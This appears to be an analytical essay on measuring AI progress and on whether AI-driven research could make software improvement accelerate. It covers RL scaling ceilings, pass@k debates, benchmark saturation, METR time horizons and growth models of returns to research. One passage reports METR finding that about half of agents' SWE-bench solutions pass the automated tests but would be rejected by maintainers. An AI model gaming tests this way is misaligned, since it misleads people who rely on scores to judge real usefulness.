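Here φ(q) is the weight of task q, c₀(q) is the lowest cost of doing it at the start, and c(q) is the lowest cost now, with computing and labour prices held fixed. A task whose cost falls from $10 to $1 contributes ln 10, or about 2.3, times its weight. The measure can still show progress after scores stop rising, for example when an agent scores the same 84 percent at a tenth of the cost. But it can't capture the first solution to a problem that no system could previously solve at any price, so scores are still needed.

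Burtsev also warns that the slope of benchmark scores can't show whether AI is speeding up its own development, because more money or more researchers could produce the same slope.

### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

A logistic curve looks almost exponential at first and then levels off. With time t counted from the curve's midpoint, its height is

y = K / (1 + e^(−rt))

where K is the ceiling and r is the early growth rate. Far below the ceiling, y is close to the pure exponential K·e^(rt). Dividing one by the other gives 1 − y/K, so the shortfall from exponential growth equals the fraction of the ceiling already reached. At 10 percent of the ceiling, the curve is only 10 percent below the exponential.

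The table compares an ability that doubles every year with two that start out doing the same but have ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 80 | 79 | 74 |
| 5 | 320 | 310 | 242 |
| 7 | 1,280 | 1,135 | 561 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 5,059 | 911 |

In practice the difference is even harder to see, because an observer has to estimate the growth rate from the same data. An exponential that grows by a factor of 1.956 a year, instead of 2, stays within 2 percent of the lowest curve for the first three years, but by year 7 it reaches 1,084, nearly twice the true value.

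A good exponential fit therefore doesn't show that there is no ceiling. Nor is a slight slowdown enough to establish a ceiling, since a pause in spending would also slow progress. The same problem arose with the two series of shrinking gains, only one of which had a limited total.

### Fitting a ceiling to reinforcement learning

Researchers can estimate a method's ceiling once its performance curve has begun to bend. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did this for language models that practised mathematics, with a program checking each answer. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and most used a model with 8 billion parameters. Every 100 training steps, they tested the model on 1,000 problems held out of training, with 16 attempts at each.

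They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of correct answers after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. This is a logistic curve with the logarithm of computation in place of time.

For the largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted a sigmoid curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then trained the model for another 50,000. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the model levelled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual form of a scaling law, fitted to the same data, gave a ceiling of 1.0. When the researchers left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74 while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645. Three further runs with a single recipe, ScaleRL, gave ceilings within 0.015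 of one another, so the researchers treated differences below 0.02 as noise.

The method did predict the 100,000-hour run, but this is a smaller success than it sounds. The published values for that run (C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70) imply that the model had made 93 percent of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and 98 percent by 100,000. The remaining rise was at most about 0.03, not much more than the noise. The researchers also fitted curves to the shorter runs up to 8,000 hours and extended the curves to 16,000, but those runs were already about 90 percent complete when the prediction began. The method also assumes that there is a ceiling, A, because the fitting program considered only values between 0.45 and 0.80.

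The ceiling depended on both the recipe and the model. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the fitted ceiling of an early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer answers raised ScaleRL's ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, although progress was slower at first. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a ceiling of 0.710 and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the training computation. Some runs with small batches of problems stagnated on outside tests while still improving on the held-out problems. A plateau in one of these runs was therefore evidence about that particular recipe, model and test, not about reinforcement learning in general.

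A year later, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the sigmoid with a formula that has no ceiling, in which the score rises by the same amount each time computation doubles. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and the curves were often nearly indistinguishable. They then extended the runs to 350 steps, which almost doubled the computation. The scores of a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while those of a model also trained on code flattened out as the sigmoid predicted. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the formula without a ceiling must fail eventually, but the first 200 steps didn't show when.

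### Does reinforcement learning teach models anything new?

Reinforcement learning has made language models much better at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches them new ways to solve problems or makes them use their existing abilities more reliably. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, more training of the same kind will eventually stall, as sharpening does.

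The main evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each try, its chance of solving it within k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1 percent, the model will probably fail on the first try but has a 92 percent chance of succeeding within 256 tries.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256. If a model solves one problem on 20 percent of tries and a second on 2 percent, its pass@1 is 11 percent and its pass@256 is nearly 100 percent. If training then raises the first probability to 90 percent but lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45 percent and pass@256 falls to 50 percent. The trained model is more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

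*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. It compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. One experiment followed Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B through 450 training steps.

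| Training steps | Pass@1, practised problems | Pass@256, practised problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, pass@1 rose by 14.9 points in the first 150 steps, 2 in the next 150 and 1.2 in the last. On practised problems it was still rising quickly, so someone who looked only at those would have missed the slowdown.

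A base model with hundreds of tries might guess the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. In one set of school mathematics problems, the base and trained models had each solved 25 of these. The base model used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of its 25, and the trained model on 23. On a harder set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved. The researchers concluded that the base model limits what this training can achieve. By contrast, a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model solved a wider range of problems.

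AlphaGo Zero found strong moves from a random start, but Yue and colleagues suggest that a language model stays confined to what it already knew because there are too many possible texts to explore at random. The model relies on its earlier training to produce anything sensible, and attempts that stray far from that training usually fail and earn no reward. The researchers left open whether much longer training would change the result.

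Supporters of longer training point to ProRL, also from 2025. According to Khatri and colleagues, its developers trained a small model for about 2,000 steps, or 16,000 GPU-hours, and reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. In 2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* made a similar claim for training in which the order of the problems matters. Another reply draws on Wen and colleagues, who showed that scoring the reasoning as well as the final answer can change which model ranks higher.

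Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, question what a falling pass@256 means. In typical training, the model tries each problem eight times per round. If it succeeds once, its estimated success rate is one in eight, which already puts its pass@256 at practically 100 percent. Further practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model abandon approaches it needs for other problems. Average pass@256 can therefore fall even while the model learns to solve some problems for the first time.

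Their own experiment fits this account. As training went from 5 to 20 passes through the same problems, pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. Early in training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. When training used only problems that the model had failed in all eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

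The newly solvable problems are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model with a 0.3 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 46 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row. Sampling the untrained model again would probably also have solved some problems it had failed before. The training experiment is more convincing because it compares overall pass@256 before and after a deliberate change.

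*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests why the two sides may be describing the same thing. A long solution works only if every step does. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes a 40-step solution about once in 7,500 tries. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95 percent a step, it succeeds about once in eight. The model can now solve problems that were practically out of reach, though it has learned no new kind of step.

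By October 2026 there was good evidence that training can either raise or lower pass@1024, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, pass@1 rose but pass@1024 fell. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on a programming test. The same mathematics training also changed pass@1024 on the 2025 examination in opposite directions for Qwen and Gemma, a Google model.

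The researchers also compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after training, with 16 tries at each. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used an approach that had not appeared in the base model's 16 tries. On one programming question, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the trained model used binary search, a faster method, in 11 of its 16 answers. Binary search may not have been new to the model, because a base model that used it 5 percent of the time would have a 44 percent chance of never using it in 16 tries.

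Yue and colleagues were right that reinforcement learning often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise finds that training can destroy rare correct approaches the base model had. But the claim that the base model sets a firm limit now looks too strong. Part of the dispute is about what counts as a "new" ability, since even random text would contain every solution given an astronomical number of tries. The practical test is whether a model can solve a problem in a feasible number of tries, and by that test training can add abilities, though not reliably. Most of these experiments used small models and a few hundred or a few thousand training steps, so they don't show where the leading laboratories' far larger training runs would stop improving.

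### Walls that moved

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that the leading AI laboratories were getting less than they had hoped from larger training runs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Many commentators concluded that progress in AI had stalled.

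Sutskever's statement may have been correct, but the conclusion didn't follow from it. Laboratories had begun to put more computation into reinforcement learning, and Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased this computation more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. Overall progress sped up even as one method slowed. An early 2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, found that progress on two broad measures had been about twice as fast since 2024 as before.

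Very low scores have also misled people. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of its hardest mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and Epoch declared the test saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the test in between and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, but the corrections can't explain most of a rise that large.

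The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best model scored 0.5 percent when the benchmark was released in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), published by the foundation, reports a score of 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software for running models. The same model scored 99.9 percent on the same day with different software that used features designed by OpenAI. Comparing the March score with the higher figure would therefore credit the model with a gain that came partly from the software.

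A test can be too hard or too easy to show improvement. A model might go from completing none of a puzzle's steps to completing half of them while its score stayed at zero. Someone who saw two versions of a model score near the bottom of ARC-AGI-3 couldn't have told from the scores whether the method had stalled or was halfway to a solution.

Rising scores can be just as misleading. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined code that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a version of the software test used for the Darwin Gödel Machine. According to *Notes*, METR's index of research updates, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half the solutions that passed the automatic tests. An agent could keep improving its score on such a test without becoming much more useful.

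### Why METR's time horizons can't settle the question

METR also publishes one of the best-known measures of AI progress. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. For several years the horizon doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time since 2024 at about three and a half months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year.

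The time-horizon trend can't currently show whether progress has stalled or sped up, because models have become too capable for the tasks to measure reliably. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. If the true horizon was 16 hours, a successor a year later would have a horizon of 16 hours after a complete stall, 128 hours if the horizon doubled every four months, or 1,024 hours if it doubled every two. The current tasks couldn't reliably distinguish these outcomes.

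Chance affects the estimate more when few tasks are long enough to test a model's limit. With only eight tasks near that limit and an even chance of completing each, the model could easily complete anywhere from two to six, and its estimated horizon would vary a great deal with the result. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to measure how long they take people, and timing a month-long task even once is expensive.

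Choices in the analysis also affect measured progress. METR's March 2026 note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* describes a correction that cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent. At a doubling time of three and a half months, that is only about five weeks of progress, so it hardly affects the long-term trend. But it could change whether progress across two or three models appears to speed up or slow down.

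Changing the required success rate can reverse the conclusion about whether progress has slowed. In the comments on *METR Time Horizons*, one reader pointed out that the horizon for 80 percent success had risen quickly up to OpenAI's o3 and then returned to its earlier, slower trend. The horizon for 50 percent success showed no clear slowdown. Another commenter wrote that some METR staff suspected noise had inflated the recent 50 percent figures. The models might also have become better at occasionally completing long tasks without becoming equally reliable.

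The post predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so fast. Such a slowdown would come from slower growth in inputs, not from a failure of the method. Testing the prediction now requires other measures, such as cost or the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### A test for a stall

To show convincingly that a method has stalled, researchers need an experiment designed to detect a stall. Suppose a team's coding agent has rewritten its own code for 20 rounds and seems to have stopped improving. The team could test this in four steps.

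1. **Fix the resources.** Run another 20 rounds with the same budget per round. Then give the old and new versions equal computation for each test problem, so that a version can't win simply by making more attempts.
2. **Use new tasks with room for improvement.** No version should have practised on them or been able to find them online. If the old version scores 40 percent and human experts score 85, the test has room in both directions.
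3. **Start again several times.** Repeat the 20 rounds from the same version, perhaps five times, and test every result. One run may fail because of a single bad change.
4. **Set the threshold in advance.** Decide, for example, that a gain of less than five points counts as a stall.

The experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues shows why new tasks are needed. After the first five passes through the training problems, the model's success on them rose from 69 to 77 percent, but its score on new problems stayed at about 72. The results of Cheng and colleagues show why a threshold is needed. Someone free to choose a test afterwards could have used BoxNet to argue that training had widened the model's abilities, or the 2024 mathematics examination to argue the opposite.

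If the five new versions' scores typically differ from their average by two points, the average gain is uncertain by about plus or minus 2.5 points. An average gain of one point would then mean a true gain between −1.5 and 3.5, which is below the threshold, so the team could call it a stall. If the average gain were four points, the true gain could be between 1.5 and 6.5, which spans the threshold, and the team would need more runs to decide.

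A method that fails this test may still be improving, but more slowly. To check, the team should run the agent for 80 further rounds instead of 20. If the gain then passes five points, the method still works but needs more rounds than before. If it doesn't, the team can say that four times as many rounds made no useful difference, although an even longer run might.

The team should also put a better language model into the same agent and test it on the same tasks. A higher score would confirm that the tasks can still measure improvement. If the agent's rewrites then produced gains again, the old model was the bottleneck.

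## When does feedback make progress accelerate?

A method that hasn't stalled may still be slowing down. When AI helps improve AI software, each improvement adds to the ability to find the next one, but the next one is usually harder to find. Progress accelerates only if the added ability outweighs the added difficulty. The economist Charles Jones published a model of this balance in 1995 to study economic growth, and much of the recent work on self-accelerating AI uses a version of it.

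### The simplest growth model

Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a fixed set of chips, and let R be research effort. The model is

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.8, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by 74 percent. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that the same effort can produce by 29 percent.

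Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software gets more research out of the same chips, so R rises in step with A. Replacing R with A gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, because the growth rate then rises as the software improves. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth continues but slows down. The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research effort, roughly the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

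In every case in the table, the first doubling takes 12 months. The last column uses the same β as the column before it but keeps research effort fixed, so there is no feedback.

| Doubling | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 (r = 1.6) | λ = β (r = 1) | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 (r = 0.63) | β = 0.8, fixed effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 9.7 months | 12 months | 14.8 months | 20.9 months |
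| 3rd | 7.9 months | 12 months | 18.2 months | 36.4 months |
| 10th | 1.8 months | 12 months | 78 months | 147 years |
| All ten | 4.7 years | 10 years | 30 years | 344 years |

When r is 1.6, each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, an unlimited number of doublings takes a total of 12/(1 − 0.81), or about 64 months using the unrounded ratio, so the model reaches infinity in a little over five years. With the exponents swapped, each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the last, so progress has no ceiling but does not accelerate.

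Even in the swapped case, the feedback brings ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, within 30 years instead of 344. A loop can therefore sustain progress far longer than a fixed research staff could, even if it never makes progress accelerate.

Progress can be fast even while it is slowing. Forethought considers a case in which software is already doubling every month when AI takes over all the research. If r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35 percent longer than the last, but software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year.

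On fixed hardware, the time a doubling takes is proportional to the computation it uses, so in this model r above 1 is also the condition for positive recursive gain in Sunehag's sense. The two conditions are no longer equivalent when people keep adding chips, data and shared knowledge, because progress can then accelerate even if comparable improvements take more and more work.

### Why no real process reaches infinity

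In the case that runs to infinity, the thirtieth doubling would take less than a day, and later ones would take minutes and then seconds. Training a new generation of AI can take months. Even if better software shortened training, running an experiment and installing its result would still take time.

According to Jafari and colleagues, for capability I to reach infinity in a finite time, its rate of increase must be at least a × I^p, where a is a positive constant and p is above 1. The case with r = 1.6 meets this condition, with p = 1.3. But the chips also have physical limits. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and memory can move data only at a limited speed. A data centre with a fixed power supply therefore has a maximum rate of computation that software can't raise.

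The exponents would probably change long before that. Estimates of λ and β come from a limited range of past progress, and ideas may not keep getting harder at the same rate over thirty more doublings. So the 64 months are the longest time that the model's assumptions could all remain true, rather than a forecast of infinite progress.

### What the estimates of r are based on

Researchers don't need to measure λ and β separately. If software has improved at a steady rate, R^λ × A^(−β) must have stayed constant. That means that λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A, so

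r = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

Falling research productivity shows only that β is above zero. It doesn't prove that feedback would die out, because r can still be well above 1. Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that research productivity had fallen in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take this to mean that steady growth in those fields needs ever more research effort. Thorstad cites an eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research between 1971 and 2014, which means that research effort had to double about 4.2 times. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years over that period, it doubled about 21 times, so r was about 21/4.2, or 5.

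Estimates for AI software are lower and less certain.

| Source | Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cited by Forethought | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Epoch AI, cited by Tadepalli | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
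| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the later rows come from a comparison in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Epoch's central estimates for three neighbouring fields, which Forethought also reports, were 1.6 for how much training data game-playing programs need, 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas, and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation.

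In the 2025 analysis that made this argument well known, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought concluded that r is probably above 1. They judged that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. This was a compromise between the training efficiency of language models, which doubles every eight months, and the cost of running them, which halves in under four months. Part of that fall in cost comes from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, while the training figure leaves out improvements made after the main training run. They also thought new abilities mattered more than efficiency, which would make r higher than efficiency data alone suggest.

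The table contains less independent evidence than its number of rows suggests. Three of the rows are about image recognition. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), acknowledge that both their paper and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. Epoch's image-recognition data also describe the computation needed for training, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on the computation each copy uses once trained.

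Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), found that their estimates of r fell on both sides of 1 and warned that the data on research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. Small choices can change whether r is above or below 1. Tadepalli gets 1.07 by dividing the yearly logarithmic growth rate of efficiency, 0.92, by that of staff at leading laboratories, 0.86. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year and staff by about 2.4. If research effort had instead grown as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, by a factor of about 3.3 a year, r would be 0.77.

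The numerator, yearly progress in algorithms, is even less certain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year for the whole process of building a model. Combined with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, the low estimate gives an r of about 0.5 and the high estimate about 2.7. The published estimates make acceleration plausible, but they can't establish whether r is above 1.

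### More researchers or better ones

A model that represents software with a single number makes quantity and quality interchangeable, so in the model, enough copies of a weak AI can do the work of a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, by the same logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

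To avoid this, Tadepalli divides research into many tasks that must all be done, and distinguishes two ways AI can improve. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computation. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so the number of AI researchers doesn't grow. Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and both must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

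Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. He combines the growth of the horizon with how human working time is spread across short and long tasks, and attributes 46 percent of the growth to better software. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. The capability estimate is 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22), compared with 1.07 for efficiency.

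Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of them, although Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves also affected the result more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

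I would trust the conclusion about efficiency less than these figures suggest.

The estimate for capability uses the length of a task to measure its difficulty. AI may remain unable to do some short research tasks, such as deciding which of two experiments should get a month of computing, long after it can complete coding tasks that take days. If so, capability could be the bottleneck after all. Tadepalli's model also includes the computation that runs the AI researchers but not the computation their experiments need.

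### Can research effort replace computing power?

The main objection to a software-driven acceleration is that AI research needs experiments, which need chips. A million automated researchers would still have to train models to find out which of their ideas work, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many they can train.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The table assumes that researchers and computing power have equal weight and that computing power stays fixed.

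| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times as many researchers | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times as much | 2 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | No limit |
| 2 | 30 times as much | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this implies for acceleration. If the elasticity is above 1, r must still exceed 1. If it is exactly 1 and the inputs have equal weight, r must exceed 2. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider that fairly implausible, since even a fixed human staff would then produce an explosion.

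The estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour comes from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. If a company buys much more computing power per employee when computing becomes cheaper relative to wages, the two inputs are probably good substitutes.

One version of the analysis gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would remove the bottleneck. The other gave −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The first version uses raw computation as an input, and computation became far cheaper relative to wages. The second uses experiments close to the size of the largest current models. Each of these experiments became more expensive, even as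 computation got cheaper, because the models grew so quickly.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The categories may not match exactly, but by that estimate OpenAI used nine times as much computing for research as for training. A constant error in the assumed ratio wouldn't affect the elasticity, but if the true ratio changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong.

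In reply to the objection, Forethought says that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments in the past. If that continues, the same chips could run more experiments each year. This answers the objection if small experiments are enough. But if ideas have to be tested near the size of the best current model, the number of experiments the same chips can run stays the same, because developers use the same algorithmic gains to make that model more powerful.

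Researchers can also get more out of each experiment. If tests at a thousandth of full size reliably predict full-size results, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu note that a one-off gain like this doesn't change the condition for an explosion. The bottleneck would keep easing only if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting full-size results from small tests.

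Computing power for training may be a separate bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones. Some new methods may therefore help only when a laboratory also trains a larger model. In the extreme case, better algorithms would eventually stop improving models trained on a fixed stock of chips. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because growing computing power led them to look for those methods. If computing power had been fixed, they might have found others.

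To help settle the matter, a laboratory could randomly assign some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option they suggest is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

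### The strength of the loop under partial automation

The analysis so far assumes that AI does all the research, so research effort R rises in proportion to software A. If people still do much of the research, doubling A less than doubles R. If R rises as A^s, the growth rate of A goes as A^(λs−β), and progress accelerates only if r × s is above 1. With r at 1.6, s must be above about 0.63.

Cunningham and colleagues split s into two parts that are easier to measure. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, one that needs no growth in staff or computing power, is

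return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the return to research, they divide threefold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency by threefold yearly growth in research inputs, which gives 1. Past models suggest that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. For progress to accelerate, those 4.5 points must therefore at least double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

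The actual figure seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, which works out to about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration.

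Ramez Naam, a technology writer, was more sceptical in a guest post on the blog *Noahpinion* in September 2026. He estimated that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2 on the scale used by Cunningham and colleagues, where an acceleration begins at 1. The table uses their formula, with each uplift spread over the same 16 points, to show which inputs would give such a result.

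| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Uplift of 1.4 times | Uplift of 2 times | Uplift of 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 3 times | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Naam's range fits either a small uplift with threefold yearly progress in algorithms or a larger uplift with slow progress, and both are possible. Technical workers in a METR survey reported uplifts of 1.4 to 2 times, though people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But with fourfold uplift and tenfold yearly progress, the feedback loop would already be past the threshold.

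Uplift on people's own tasks also overstates the gain in research effort, because experiments still need computing power. If labour and computing power had equal weight and an elasticity of 1, a fourfold gain in labour would only double research effort, and the strength in the middle row would fall from 0.56 to 0.28. Averaging over 16 points understates the current strength if recent models help more than earlier ones did. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points, the current strength would be 1.13.

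Naam also points to how little AI does alone. He cites OpenAI's finding that its models, working without help, succeeded 80 percent of the time only on those of the company's own research tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. This is good evidence against full automation in the near future, but weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback, because an assistant that needs correcting four times an hour can still make a researcher much more productive. Naam's estimate is reasonable given the uncertain data, but a factor of 2 is about as easy to defend as a factor of 10.

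In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors called their calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The loop can also get stronger with no change in software. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their condition, so the total could exceed 1 even when the software loop alone does not. They expect the economic loop to work more slowly.

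### Growth spurts

An acceleration may also end soon after it starts, because AI will help with some parts of research more than others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each take 50 days, and that AI can speed up only one. Making that process ten times faster cuts the total from 100 days to 55. Making it another ten times faster saves only 4.5 more days. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of brief acceleration a growth spurt.

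A part of the process may also be close to its limit. If the code on the chips already runs at half the maximum possible speed, AI can at most double that speed, however good it becomes at writing such code. The biggest gains will probably come where results are easy to check, as in making models run faster, with smaller gains in designing new kinds of model.

AI's ability to improve algorithms could accelerate without most of its other abilities doing so, because the feedback loop needs only the abilities that AI research uses. Progress in other work might depend on data that better code can't supply. Software and mathematics could then advance extremely fast while the effect on the wider economy grew slowly.

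### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

Burtsev describes the same balance with a reproduction number, by analogy with epidemics. A disease spreads when each infected person infects more than one other on average. In AI development, an improvement amplifies itself when it leads to a larger improvement in the next development cycle. The number is

R_AI = χa / σ

Here a is how much a small gain in capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that reaches the next system after testing, review and training, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 10 percent, 60 percent of that benefit reaches the next system, and further progress becomes 8 percent harder. R_AI is then 6/8, or 0.75, and the effect fades from one cycle to the next. If faster review raised the share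 to 90 percent, R_AI would be 9/8, or about 1.13, and the effect would grow even though the AI was no more capable.

In the simplest growth model, with capability measured as the logarithm of A, a = λ and σ = β, so R_AI = rχ. Even when r is above 1, progress won't accelerate if too many of the improvements that AI finds never make it into the next system.

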